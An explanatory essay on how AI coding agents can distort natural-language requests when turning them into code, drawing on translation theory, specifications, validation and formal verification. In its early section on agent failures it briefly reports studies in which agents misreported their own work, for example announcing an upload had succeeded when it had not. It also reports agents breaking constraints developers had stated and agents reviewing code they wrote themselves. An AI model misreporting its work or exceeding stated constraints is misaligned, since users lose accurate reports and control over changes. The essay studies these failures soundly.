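# Checking whether a natural-language request survived translation into code or action

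## From a request to a program: what can go wrong in between

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and write files and run commands. A person tells it what they want in ordinary language ("remove the duplicates from this list", "add a page where customers can cancel an order"), and the agent translates the request, usually into a program. It can also translate a request into a formal notation or a sequence of actions, such as sending messages and moving files. Like any translation, the result can drop part of the meaning, add something or change it.

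A wrong translation of this kind is easy to miss because the program still runs and produces output. Someone who cannot read code will find it hard to tell whether it is the program they wanted.

### The links in the chain

A person starts with an intent, which is what they want, including things they would never think to mention. They put some of that into a request. The agent may then write a specification, a statement of what the program must do that is precise enough for a machine to check. Often it writes the program directly instead. The program's behaviour is what it does when it runs on particular data on a particular machine.

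| Link | What can go wrong | What a machine can check |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to request | The person omits something that seemed obvious, or picks words with two readings | Nothing, since only the person knows the intent |
| Request to specification | The specification captures the wrong reading, or part of the right one | Form, and often whether the specification contradicts itself |
| Specification to program | The program breaks the specification on some input | The whole link: on chosen inputs by testing, on all inputs if a proof succeeds |
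| Request straight to program | The program follows the wrong reading, ignores part of the request or has a bug | Whether the program compiles and runs |
| Program to behaviour | The program meets data, software versions or file paths that its author did not expect | Much of it, by running the program and recording what happens |

A machine can in principle settle whether the two ends of a link match if both are formal text. When one end is ordinary language, the best available check is the judgement of another language model, which may misread the request in the same way the agent did.

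In real sessions, coding agents fail at every stage from reading the request to reporting the result. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found 16,118 episodes in the logs of 20,574 sessions in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 27% of these episodes, the agent had misread the developer's intent. Of those misreadings, 44% came from a gap in the request. For example, one developer asked for pagination, meaning pages to click through, and got infinite scrolling. More often, in 38% of episodes, the agent broke a constraint the developer had stated. One agent turned a minimal database change, allowing empty values in a single column, into a full migration. Faulty code accounted for 18% of episodes. In 23%, the agent misreported its own work, for instance by announcing that an upload had succeeded when it had not. The percentages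 overlap because one episode can fall into several categories.

Developers caught every one of these episodes. A misreading that nobody spotted, or that a developer quietly repaired, does not appear in the logs, so the study does not measure how often a wrong translation goes unnoticed. In the months that Tang and colleagues could compare, February 2025 to April 2026, the rate of such episodes fell, but broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of them. The agents seem to have improved faster at writing working code than at following developers' requests.

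### One request, two programs

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the input [1,2,3,2,4], someone who wants to keep one copy of each number expects [1,2,3,4], while someone who wants to remove every number that occurs more than once expects [1,3,4].

A typical language model answers with one line of Python, `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, which keeps the first copy of each number and returns [1,2,3,4]. Another program, `[x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]`, keeps only the numbers that appear once and returns [1,3,4]. Both run without error, and a programmer who compared either one with the request would find nothing wrong, since each correctly translates one reading of it. On a list with no repeats, such as [4,7,9], they give the same result, so a test on that list would pass whichever program the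 agent had written.

A postcondition specifies what must be true of a program's output, given its input, and it can distinguish [1,3,4] from [1,2,3,4]. Lahiri writes a two-part postcondition for the person who wanted [1,3,4]. The first part, `all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)`, requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input. The output [1,2,3,4] fails because 2 occurs twice in the input. The second part requires every number that occurs exactly once in the input to appear in the result. Without it, an empty list would pass. The output [1,3,4] satisfies both parts.

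The postcondition records a choice between the two readings, and whoever wrote it had to know what the person meant. The outputs [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4] also satisfy both parts, although the first is in a different order and the second contains a duplicate. The postcondition is enough to tell the two readings apart, which is what Lahiri offers it for, but it fully describes what the person wanted only if they did not care about order or repeats.

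### Faithful, too strict and too loose

We need a definition of intent to say exactly how it falls short. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) define intent as the set *I* of all input-output pairs that the person would accept. For the person who wanted [1,3,4] from the input [1,2,3,2,4], *I* includes that pair but not the pair of [1,2,3,2,4] and [1,2,3,4]. Where the request is ambiguous, *I* follows the reading that the person had in mind.

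A specification also picks out a set of pairs, S, which are the ones it allows. The specification is **faithful** if S = I. It is **too loose** if it allows an unintended pair, one that is in S but not in I. It is **too strict** if it rejects an intended pair, one that is in I but not in S.

Dai and colleagues illustrate both errors with a programming exercise. The task is to find the last position in a list at which a number is smaller than the one before it, and to return -1 if there is no such position. Counting from 0, the answer for [6,0,1,2,3] is 1, because 0 is smaller than 6 and the numbers only rise after that. A specification that accepts the correct position but also accepts -1 for any list is too loose. One that requires a position for every list is too strict, because it rejects -1, the only right answer for [1,2,3]. A specification can also have both faults at once. If a person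 wants the numbers kept in their original order but the specification requires them sorted, then for the input [3,1] it rejects the correct output, [3,1], and accepts a wrong one, [1,3].

Papers often discuss these errors using the terms "sound" and "complete", but not always with the same meanings. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid behaviour, and complete if it rejects invalid behaviour. Dai and colleagues define the two words the other way round.

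The definition of intent simplifies in a few ways. People care about more than input and output. Someone who asks for a list without duplicates also expects that the program will not delete their files or take an hour, and Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean for a program that responds to events as they arrive. Intent also may not be settled when the work begins. Tang and colleagues note that developers refine their requests turn by turn and often change direction once they see what the agent has made. Finally, a program usually commits to one output per input even where the person would accept several. This does not make the program too strict, because it only has to produce an acceptable output for every input that matters.

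### Verification and validation

Two questions now come apart. Does the code meet the specification? That is verification. Is it the right specification? That is validation.

There are good tools for verifying code. A test checks the code on one input. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that code meets a specification on every allowed input. If it fails, the code may still be correct, because the proof may be too hard to find. Lahiri describes a range of specifications that such tools can use, from single tests to special-purpose languages from which a machine generates the code.

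Validation needs an oracle, something that decides whether an output is right. Another sorting program can be the oracle for a sorting program, but only the user can ultimately be the oracle for intent, as Lahiri stresses, because the intent exists nowhere else. Anything else, such as a set of tests or a second model's opinion, is a substitute that someone must have checked.

One way to test a specification is with a mutant, which is a program, specification or output that someone has deliberately altered to see if a check catches the change. Dai and colleagues alter a program for the exercise above, which searches backwards through the list, so that it stops one step early and never looks at position 1. On [6,0,1,2,3] the mutant wrongly returns -1. The too-loose specification accepts -1 for any list, so the mutant survives. A verifier could even produce a valid proof that this broken program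 meets that specification for every possible list, since it always returns either the right position or -1. A faithful specification rejects the mutant on this input.

Mutants are of limited help with validation. Lahiri describes a method that takes a known correct pair of input and output, changes the output, and counts how often the specification rejects the result. This can expose a loose specification without any program. But the method relies on someone to judge which pairs are correct, and a person who reads "remove duplicates" differently would supply different pairs.

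### Who reads the code

Before there were agents, programmers also misunderstood requests, but a programmer in doubt could ask, and a colleague often read the result. Agents rarely stop to ask for clarification, according to *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to have their work logged. Agents wrote 55% of the lines that these developers committed, meaning saved into the project's history. In 41% of sessions, they wrote more than 99%. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% some months later. These volunteers are early adopters, so the figures may not apply to all developers. AI's share of the code is higher still at Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's own model had written more than 80% of the code going into its codebase,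 and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are a fair measure of how much somebody would have to read. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up.

Some developers have stopped trying to read all the generated code. In vibe coding, a term Andrej Karpathy introduced in early 2025, the developer describes what they want and often accepts the result based on how it behaves. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 266 sources on the practice in *Vibe Coding in Software Development* and found no agreement on how much code review it involves. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) takes back his advice from two years earlier to review every generated line. He still wants every change to get some review and have a person who answers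 for it, but he thinks agents can do part of the reviewing.

Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said that their organisations already rely on agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the results call for some caution. Public records partly support them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For (2026)* examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Among reviewed pull requests written by agents, 58% were reviewed only by agents and 8% only by humans. But agents were also the only reviewers for 53% of the reviewed pull requests that humans had written, and a maintainer can read a change without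 leaving a comment, so the records may miss some human review.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of agent-written changes that projects accepted with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% in early 2026, about the same as for human-written changes. They add that such trends can reverse with defensible choices in the analysis. A central one is how to count the developer who gave the agent its instructions. For 40% of the agent-written changes, that developer was the only person who examined the change. This looks worse than an independent review for finding bugs, but it may well be better for checking intent, because the developer knows what the request was supposed to mean and an outsider has only the text.

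That advantage helps little if the person cannot read code, and many people who now use agents are not programmers by trade. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found users from business, management, the arts and the sciences, among others. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The two kinds of decision can be hard to separate. With "Remove duplicates", the choice between the programs looks like a detail of execution, but it determines what the user gets.

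The most detailed evidence on how people check comes from scientists. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 accounts from a survey in the summer of 2025, nearly all from the United States. In each, a researcher described one task done with an AI tool, most often ChatGPT, and how they decided the result was acceptable. Researchers ran the code in 53% of accounts, inspected its output in 23%, read the code in 19% and looked at a plot in 16%. They mentioned automated tests in 3% and review by a colleague in 2%. The median respondent had programmed for six years. Respondents were recalling a single episode and may have done more checking than they mentioned.

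Running the code is a sensible check when a mistake would be visible in the output. Respondents who had asked for a plot could see whether it was the one they wanted, and one called it "literally visually validated". A mistake in cleaning a large table is harder to see. If the tool misinterprets "duplicates", it still returns a table without duplicates, but one a little shorter than it should be. One respondent avoided this problem by making two small files for which the answer was easy to work out and running the code on them. That would expose the misinterpretation, provided the files contained a repeated entry.

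The scientists' confidence in their own evaluation was linked to their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task without it. It was not reliably linked to which evaluation methods they reported or how many they used. One scientist admitted reading less of the code as it became longer and more complicated.

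## What translation theory says about loss

People who commission a translation usually cannot read it, so translators and scholars have long argued over how closely translators should follow the wording of a text and what they should do where it is vague.

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an agent to "email every customer who has not paid". To find the addresses, the agent translates part of this request into a database query in SQL. It is 10 June, and the firm's records list five customers, each with one invoice for £100.

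| Customer | Paid so far | Payment due | Account | What the query must settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | £0 | 1 May | Open | Nothing, since she has not paid on any reading |
| Ben | £60 | 1 May | Open | Whether someone who has paid part of a bill "has not paid" |
| Cleo | (blank) | 1 May | Open | Whether a missing record means that she paid nothing |
| Dev | £0 | 30 June | Open | Whether the request covers bills that are not yet due |
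| Eve | £0 | 1 May | Closed | Whether a former customer still counts as a customer |

The agent could select customers where `paid = 0`, which returns Ada, Dev and Eve. Or it could use `paid < amount AND due_date < '2026-06-10' AND status = 'open'`, which returns Ada and Ben. A programmer could defend either query, but only Ada appears in both results.

Neither query returns Cleo. In SQL, comparing a blank field with a number is neither true nor false, and the database returns only rows where the condition is true. If some invoices come from software that leaves the field blank until the first payment arrives, both queries miss customers who have paid nothing.

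### What the target language makes people state

The linguist Roman Jakobson, in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), distinguished three kinds of translation: rewording within one language, translation from one language into another, and "transmutation" of words into nonverbal signs, such as music or film. Agents do something like all three. An agent might reword the request as "find customers with overdue invoices", then write the SQL query, then send the messages. What Jakobson wrote about translation between languages describes the query well, although SQL is an odd fit for his scheme because it borrows English words but nobody speaks it.

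Roman Jakobson argued that any language can express any information, but that languages differ in what their speakers have to state. To translate "I hired a worker" into Russian, a translator needs to know whether the worker was a man or a woman and whether the hiring was completed, because the Russian noun and verb show both. An English speaker may find the question of the worker's sex irrelevant or even indiscreet. The Russian sentence leaves open whether it was "a" worker or "the" worker.

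SQL is an extreme case of this. The owner can say "has not paid" without having thought about part payments, but a query returns a definite list, and Ben is either on it or not. Leaving out a condition also affects who is on the list. If the query has no date condition, Dev gets a reminder nearly three weeks before his bill is due.

Jakobson added that a message loses less when it has more context around it. An agent that can look up last month's reminders is more likely to interpret "Ben" correctly than one that has only the sentence. Meaning can also change a lot over several successive translations. Jiří Levý's 1967 essay *Translation as a Decision Process* (2012) discusses an experiment in which a passage of English philosophy was translated into French and back, twice. "Day light" became "lumière franche", then "open light", then "flamme libre" and finally "unconfined flame". Each step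 is easy to understand on its own. An agent that turns a request into a plan, the plan into a list of tasks and the tasks into code runs the same risk, at least if it stops checking the original request.

Levý compares translating to a game such as chess, in which each move affects the choices that follow. He thinks an English translator of Brecht's play *Der gute Mensch von Sezuan*, for example, has to choose between *The Good Man* and *The Good Woman of Sechuan*, and that the choice then shapes the grammar, the interpretation of the main character and the staging. The unpaid-customers query requires a similar early choice. The agent can look for unpaid invoices, or it can add up what each customer owes and has paid. Suppose a customer overpaid one bill by £40 and underpaid the next by £40. An agent that looks for unpaid invoices sends her a reminder, but one that works with balances does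 not. The second agent will then have trouble with due dates, because a balance does not show which bill is late.

When a translator has to be more specific than the author was, Levý calls this a surplus decision. In one English sentence, a lord jumps into a cab and "goes" to the railroad. Russian has no verb as general as "go", so the translator had to decide how the lord travelled. The translator also decided that the lord was driven rather than driving himself, though Russian did not require this. Both decisions were safe because the word "cab" supported them. Levý thinks the danger of misreading is greatest when the translator has to decide and the context supports neither option. He recommends searching wider and wider contexts, from the whole book to the author's other works and the literary conventions of the time. For Ben, this might mean the firm's payment terms and its earlier reminders.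 If those do not help, an agent can ask the owner, an option that a translator of Shakespeare does not have.

Agents can also make decisions that nothing requires or supports, which Levý calls pure arbitrariness. For example, an agent might skip debts under £5 because chasing them seems petty.

Human translators may tend to spell things out. In *Shifts of cohesion and coherence in translation*, Shoshana Blum-Kulka (1986) proposed the "explicitation hypothesis", that translations state the links between parts of a text more explicitly than the originals do because translators work out those links as they interpret. Levý had already found, in an experiment described in the historical overview *1960s–1970s*, that average and bad translations tended to generalise and clarify the meaning. Bakti (2025), in *The development of interpreting competence*, cites supporting evidence from several language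 pairs. However, Blum-Kulka's hypothesis excludes any increase in explicitness that comes from differences between the two languages, so it does not cover most of the detail in an SQL query, which the agent cannot leave out.

Kamenická (2007), in *Defining explicitation in translation*, draws a more useful distinction. A translator makes something explicit if it can be recovered from the context of the original, and adds something if it cannot. When a Czech translator of a David Lodge novel replaced "Heathrow" with an airport in London, the translator was making the location explicit, because English readers already knew where Heathrow was. In the query, a condition on the due date makes something explicit if the firm's invoices allow 30 days for payment. A condition that removes Eve is an addition unless something in the records or the conversation supports it. Kamenická admits that the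 answer can depend on how much context one allows. This is a difficulty with agents, because an agent that can search a firm's entire email archive will find some support for almost any reading.

### Wording or purpose

Eugene Nida, who worked on Bible translations, holds in *Principles of Correspondence* (1964) that no translation is fully exact, so a translator has to choose what kind of closeness to aim for. Formal equivalence keeps as close as possible to the form and content of the original. Dynamic equivalence aims to give new readers much the same relationship to the message as the first readers had. A formal translation of Romans 16:16 tells Christians to greet one another with a "holy kiss" and explains the custom in a footnote, while J. B. Phillips's dynamic version tells them to "give one another a hearty handshake all around".

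The condition `paid = 0` is the formal translation of "has not paid", about as close to the words as SQL allows. The longer query is closer to what an experienced bookkeeper might do on hearing the request. Nida says a person at home in both languages and cultures should respond to a dynamic translation, "That is just the way we would say it." For the query, this person would have to know both SQL and how the firm treats people who pay late, and a small firm may not employ anyone who knows both.

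The German theorist Hans Vermeer gave purpose, which he called *skopos* (Greek for "aim"), an even larger role. In an essay in *The Translation Studies Reader* (Venuti, 2012), he argues that no text has a single correct translation, because the right one depends on what the translation is for. The client should therefore state the purpose when commissioning the work. If the purpose is unclear or unrealistic, the translator, as the expert, should negotiate.

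The owner did not say what the email was for, and who should receive it depends on its purpose. If she wants to collect overdue money, Eve belongs on the list because she still owes £100, even though she has closed her account. If the email warns people that the firm will soon suspend their service, Eve should not get it. If it gives new bank details to everyone who still has something to pay, Dev should get it too.

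*Towards a General Theory of Translational Action* (Reiß and Vermeer 2014, first published in German in 1984) ranks a translation's purpose first, whether it makes sense to its readers second, and fidelity to the source third. Christiane Nord, who translated the book, recalls that critics accused Reiß and Vermeer of going beyond the limits of translation proper. Felber makes a similar complaint about dynamic equivalence in *Functional equivalence*, a critique of Nida's influence, writing that many newer Bible translations stray far from their source.

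The critics have a point, and it is stronger for agents, which often have to guess the purpose. A wrong guess can justify almost any departure from the wording. If the agent drops Eve because it assumes the owner only cares about current customers, it may have overridden the word "every". In the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, developers objected more often to broken constraints than to misread intent. This seems a good reason for agents to treat explicit wording as binding and use the purpose to fill gaps. Vermeer's theory allows this, since he accepts that staying as close as possible to the original can itself be the purpose.

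His account of how to recognise success is harder to accept. Reiß and Vermeer consider a translation successful as long as nobody protests. Dev may well protest about an early reminder, but Cleo will not complain about one she never received, and the owner will find out only if she notices that the money has not arrived.

### Deciding, leaving open or adding a note

Sometimes a translator can avoid the choice. Jakobson gives the example of translating "She has brothers" into a language with one form for two things and another for more than two. The translator can choose a form, or write "She has either two or more than two brothers" and let the listener decide. An agent could do the same by returning Ada on one list and Ben, Cleo, Dev and Eve on another, marked as doubtful. This works only if somebody looks at the lists before the emails go out.

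Vermeer gives the example of a man who left money to two nephews and folded his will while the ink was wet. Because of a blot, one phrase could be read as *deux cent mille francs*, two hundred thousand francs to each, or as *d'eux cent mille francs*, one hundred thousand to each of them. If a German court is hearing the case, the translator should add a note explaining both readings, because the judge has to decide between them. If the story is a minor incident in a novel, a note would interrupt it, so the translator should look for a similar ambiguity in German, perhaps a misplaced comma in a number.

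The owner is in the judge's position. If the agent runs the query and sends the emails in one step, it makes the decision for her.

Translators have long marked their own additions. Nida mentions brackets, footnotes and the italics of the King James Bible. Programmers can write comments, notes in the code that the machine skips. But an owner who never opens the code will not see them, so the agent has to tell her what it added in the language of her request, as tools that list an agent's assumptions try to do. The note should also state the consequence. The owner can act on "Cleo will not get an email because her payment record is blank", while "Blank payment fields are treated as unknown" will mean little to most people.

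Every note takes time to read, and twenty are too many for one email. Levý observes that translators settle for the solution that promises the most effect for the least effort. They are also pessimists, accepting only solutions that even their least sympathetic readers would find minimally acceptable. He calls this a minimax strategy. In game theory, minimax means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which describes translators' pessimism better than their economy of effort.

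The game theorists' rule is a useful guide to when an agent may decide alone. The firm cannot take back a reminder to Dev, but it can send him one tomorrow, so an agent that cannot reach the owner should leave him out and tell her. If the email is a final notice that the firm must send by a legal deadline, not sending it may be worse. If the owner only wants a rough idea of how many people have not paid, the agent can probably choose without asking.

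### When several translations fit all the evidence

All this assumes that the owner's words have a right reading for the agent to find. The American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted this about translation in general. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist studying a language unknown to outsiders. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on various occasions to see if people agree. But whenever a rabbit is present, so are rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so a speaker whose word meant either of those would agree on exactly the same occasions.

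The linguist could point at a rabbit's ear and then its foot and ask if this is the same gavagai as that, but she must first have translated the local expression for "is the same as". If she translates it as "belongs to the same animal as", the answers fit "rabbit part" just as well. Quine concludes that rival translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers say, or would say if asked, and still contradict one another. He also thinks there is no further fact about which manual is right. A year earlier, Jakobson had made the more modest claim that pointing at a piece of cheese does not show whether the word "cheese" means this piece, all camembert, any milk product or even the box. He concluded that we need words to explain other words.

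The firm's records contain a small version of the rabbit problem. The agent's program could send one email per customer, one per unpaid invoice or one per address on file. All three programs do the same thing for Ada, who has one invoice and one address, but they differ for a customer with two unpaid invoices.

Noam Chomsky replied to Quine, in *Quine's Empirical Assumptions*, that evidence never singles out one theory in physics either, yet physicists do not conclude that there is nothing to be right about. Quine answered that translation is worse off, because even all the facts of physics would not decide between rival translation manuals. Gareth Evans, in *Identity and Predication* (1975), looked at how words combine. If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", people should accept their phrase for "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with a white foot. If they do not, this is evidence for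 "rabbit". A defender of Quine can save the other reading by also reinterpreting the word for "white", but the manual becomes more and more contrived. John Searle, in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987), objected that each of us knows in our own case whether we mean rabbits or parts of rabbits, so something must be wrong with a theory that leaves no difference between them.

Quine's linguist can already ask the speaker as many questions as she likes, so being able to question the speaker does not remove the problem. For requests to agents, though, his strong conclusion is not a worry. If two readings agree on every email that the owner would accept or reject, in every possible state of the records, they describe the same intent, and any remaining difference between them cannot lead to a wrong email.

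In practice, the owner can answer only a limited number of questions. Two queries may agree on every case she has considered and differ next year, when the firm issues its first refund. The agent also won't ask about Cleo if it doesn't know that some payment fields are blank. When it does ask about part payments, the owner may be deciding what she wants for the first time. This looks more like Vermeer's negotiation between client and translator than like fieldwork on an unknown language.

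### Why compilers can do better

A compiler is also a translator. It turns source code into processor instructions, which programmers usually trust without checking. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a mathematical proof that justifies this trust. Xavier Leroy, who led the work, explains the proof in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009).

The proof needs a formal semantics for both languages, meaning exact rules for what a program in each of them does, step by step. These rules determine a set of possible behaviours, B(P), for any program P. Behaviour here means what an observer could see from outside, such as input, output and whether the program ever stops. Suppose CompCert translates a source program P into a target program T without reporting an error. Provided that P does nothing the rules of C leave undefined, the theorem guarantees that

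B(T) ⊆ B(P).

The translated program never does anything that the original did not allow. To prove this, Leroy and his colleagues defined when a state of one running program matches a state of the other. They then showed that the two programs start in matching states and stay in matching states as they run. CompCert translates in many small stages, each with its own proof, and these combine into a proof for the whole compiler. A proof checker verified all of these proofs.

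The guarantee has held up well in tests. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, used randomly generated programs to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers. The wrong translations they found in CompCert came from parts the proof did not cover.

Compilers also make choices without reporting them. In the C expression `f() + g()`, the two functions may run in either order, so if each prints a word, the words can appear in either order. This is harmless because the C standard allows both orders, but no such standard defines which readings of "has not paid" are acceptable.

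*Translation Validation* (1998), by Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, proposes checking each translation after the compiler has made it, instead of proving the compiler correct. A separate program, the validator, compares source and target and tries to prove that the target only does what the source allows. Like a verifier, it can fail to prove that a correct translation is correct. The validator does not depend on how the translator works, so the translator could be a language model. If an agent rewrites the owner's slow query, a validator may be able to prove that the new query always returns the same customers as the old one.

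With the original request, such a proof cannot begin, because there is no agreed B(P) for an English sentence. Linguists have made some progress in this direction. Since Richard Montague's work around 1970, they have given parts of English a formal semantics, and the owner's request would come out roughly as

∀x ((customer(x) ∧ ¬paid(x)) → email(x)).

This means that for every x, if x is a customer and x has not paid, the agent should email x. It makes the roles of "every" and "not" clear, but it doesn't define "paid" or "customer", the words that cause the trouble with Ben, Cleo, Dev and Eve.

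### Running the translation

Nida (1964), in *Criteria to be Used in Judging Translations*, names "equivalence of response" as one of three basic criteria, but he admits that translators cannot always be sure how the original audience responded. A program's effects are much easier to observe, so in this respect an agent's client is better off than the reader of a translated novel. The owner may not understand the query, but she can run it without sending anything and read the names it returns. If she sees Dev on the list, she can say that his bill is not due yet.

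She is worse off in another respect, because human readers often repair a bad translation as they read. Reiß and Vermeer give an example from the *Odyssey*. In A. T. Murray's English version, a woman folds and smooths a tunic and then hangs it on a peg, where it would unfold. A reader who notices this can guess that something is wrong, and perhaps that the tunic hung over a rail, as Reiß and Vermeer suggest.

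Suppose the agent queries a database for all customers whose number does not appear in the payments table. A bank transfer then arrives that nobody can match to a customer, and a clerk records it with the customer number left blank. A clerk checking the table on paper would skip that line, but SQL treats the blank as an unknown number that could belong to any customer, so no customer counts as missing from the table. The query returns an empty list without an error message, and nobody gets a reminder.

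## Formal specifications and what a proof does not cover

A specification could have caught that empty list. If the agent had also specified that every customer with an overdue invoice must appear on the list, a machine could have compared the list with the records and reported who was missing. But if the agent had specified only that everyone on the list must have an overdue invoice, the empty list would have passed, because there is nobody on it to fail the check.

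Both statements are true of the list the owner wanted, and both are precise enough for a machine. A person can only tell that one of them is too loose by reading it and thinking about what it allows.

### What a machine checks and what a person must read

Lahiri arranges specifications in four groups, from single examples to domain-specific languages, which are small languages for one kind of job. Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the elements common to two lists, `a` and `b`.

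| Kind | Example | What a machine checks | On which inputs | What the user must read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | For [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the result is [2,3] | Whether the output matches | One | One example |
| Run-time contract | `all(x in a and x in b for x in result)` | Whether the condition holds when the program runs | Whatever inputs come up in use | Lines of ordinary code |
| Logical contract | ∀x (x ∈ result ⇒ x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b) | Whether a proof exists that the condition always holds | Every input the contract covers | Logical formulas and the definitions they use |
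| Domain-specific language | None for this request, but some exist for message formats | Whether the description is well formed, after which a generator writes the program | Every input | The whole description |

Someone who has never programmed can read the test and see that 2 and 3 are in both lists. The test does not cover any other pair of lists.

A run-time contract also covers inputs that nobody thought of in advance. However, it finds an error only when some input triggers it, perhaps while a customer is using the program, and the checking slows the program down. In 2024, Madeline Endres and colleagues tested whether language models could write such conditions. Lahiri, who took part in the work, reports that the models' postconditions caught about one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection from large Java projects. Some of these bugs had escaped Daikon, an older tool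 that infers conditions by watching a program run and so has no access to what anyone wanted the program to do. The models of 2024 are long out of date, and the result matters mainly as an early sign that models could get some of the intent from a description in ordinary language.

A logical contract has a postcondition and usually a precondition, which states the inputs that the contract covers. In languages such as Dafny and Verus (which adds contracts to Rust), a verifier tries to prove that the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition. It often needs hints, such as a condition that stays true on every pass through a loop. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a C function that adds a value to the end of a list has 16 lines of code and needs 34 more lines of definitions and hints.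 The user doesn't need to read the hints, because the verifier checks them, but does need to read the contract and the definitions that the contract uses.

Specifications can still be a lot to read. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median specification length of 16 lines for DafnyBench, which includes many textbook algorithms, and 117 lines for SWE-Proof, a set of tasks from real Python projects. A typical SWE-Proof task has four preconditions and eight postconditions. Lahiri is somewhat hopeful about conditions that hold for a whole module, since one of them can replace hundreds of contracts on single functions. The tool claimcheck takes another approach and translates contracts back into English.

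### Generating the program from the specification

A specification written in a domain-specific language can be complete enough for a machine to generate the program from it. In *3DGen*, Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) did this for parsers, the programs that read incoming data and decide whether it is well formed. Mistakes in parsers are dangerous because attackers can choose the input. The Linux parser for TCP, one of the Internet's basic protocols, contained a memory error for nearly 20 years until developers fixed it in 2019.

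Internet standards describe message formats in prose and diagrams. 3DGen uses agents, which ran on GPT-4 in the experiments, to translate these documents into 3D, a small language for describing formats. A tool called EverParse then turns the 3D description into C code. EverParse's proofs guarantee that the code has no memory errors and accepts exactly the messages that the description allows, so nobody has to read the C.

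Someone does have to read the 3D description. One TCP option, for example, contains a two-byte number. Network protocols usually send the larger part of a number first, so the bytes 5 and 180 mean 5 × 256 + 180 = 1,460. The author has to write `UINT16BE` to get this order in 3D. If the author forgets the convention and writes `UINT16`, a mistake Fakhoury and colleagues warn about, the proof still succeeds, but the parser reads the same bytes as 180 × 256 + 5 = 46,085.

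3DGen tests a description with a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical constraints. The solver constructs messages that the description accepts, messages it rejects and messages on which two candidate descriptions disagree. Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, then labels each message as valid or invalid, and the agents revise the description until it agrees with the labels. This would not catch the byte-order mistake if nothing else in the message depends on the number, because the correct and mistaken descriptions accept the same messages and differ only in the value they assign to the number.

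Fakhoury and colleagues applied 3DGen to 20 network formats. In 11 cases, it found a rule in the standard that Wireshark does not enforce. For seven formats, they also had descriptions that experts had written by hand, and three of these were wrong. In two cases, the generated description agreed with Wireshark but lacked a rule that the experts had included. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore advise against using 3DGen to blindly copy an old tool's behaviour, and recommend refining the description and building up a set of tests step by step.

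Experts needed 18 months to write about 5,000 lines of 3D for Microsoft's network software, so help with the translation is useful. But message formats are an unusually good case because they come with a written standard, a language made for them and an existing program that can label examples, none of which is available to the firm owner who wants to email her customers.

### 180 million lines of proof

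Proofs used to take too much work for most software. According to Fan and colleagues, experts spent four person-years verifying one component of Amazon Web Services, the engine that decides who may access what.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

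A machine can check the 180 million lines, but people have to judge the statement that the proofs establish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement is that for any input under 64 MB, a test program that calls the library exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux. The researchers at Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, who chose to prove this did not need to ask each library's users what they wanted, because hardly anyone wants software that crashes. The same kind of statement works for all 239 test programs, so a reviewer who understands one can understand the rest.

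This is an achievement for security, but the statement leaves out almost everything that distinguishes one library from another. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file could satisfy it unless the developers had written an assertion to rule this out.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an engineer at Anthropic who had a model formalise one of the company's software libraries. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run does not yet show whether the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing what to prove. Their company does verification work, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but experiments with machine-written contracts support it.

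### How a proof can succeed and mean little

A verifier proves statements of the form

{P} C {Q}.

This means that whenever the program C starts with an input that satisfies the precondition P, and finishes, its output satisfies the postcondition Q. The statement is true of any program if no input satisfies P, as with a contract that covers only lists with fewer than zero elements, or if every possible output satisfies Q.

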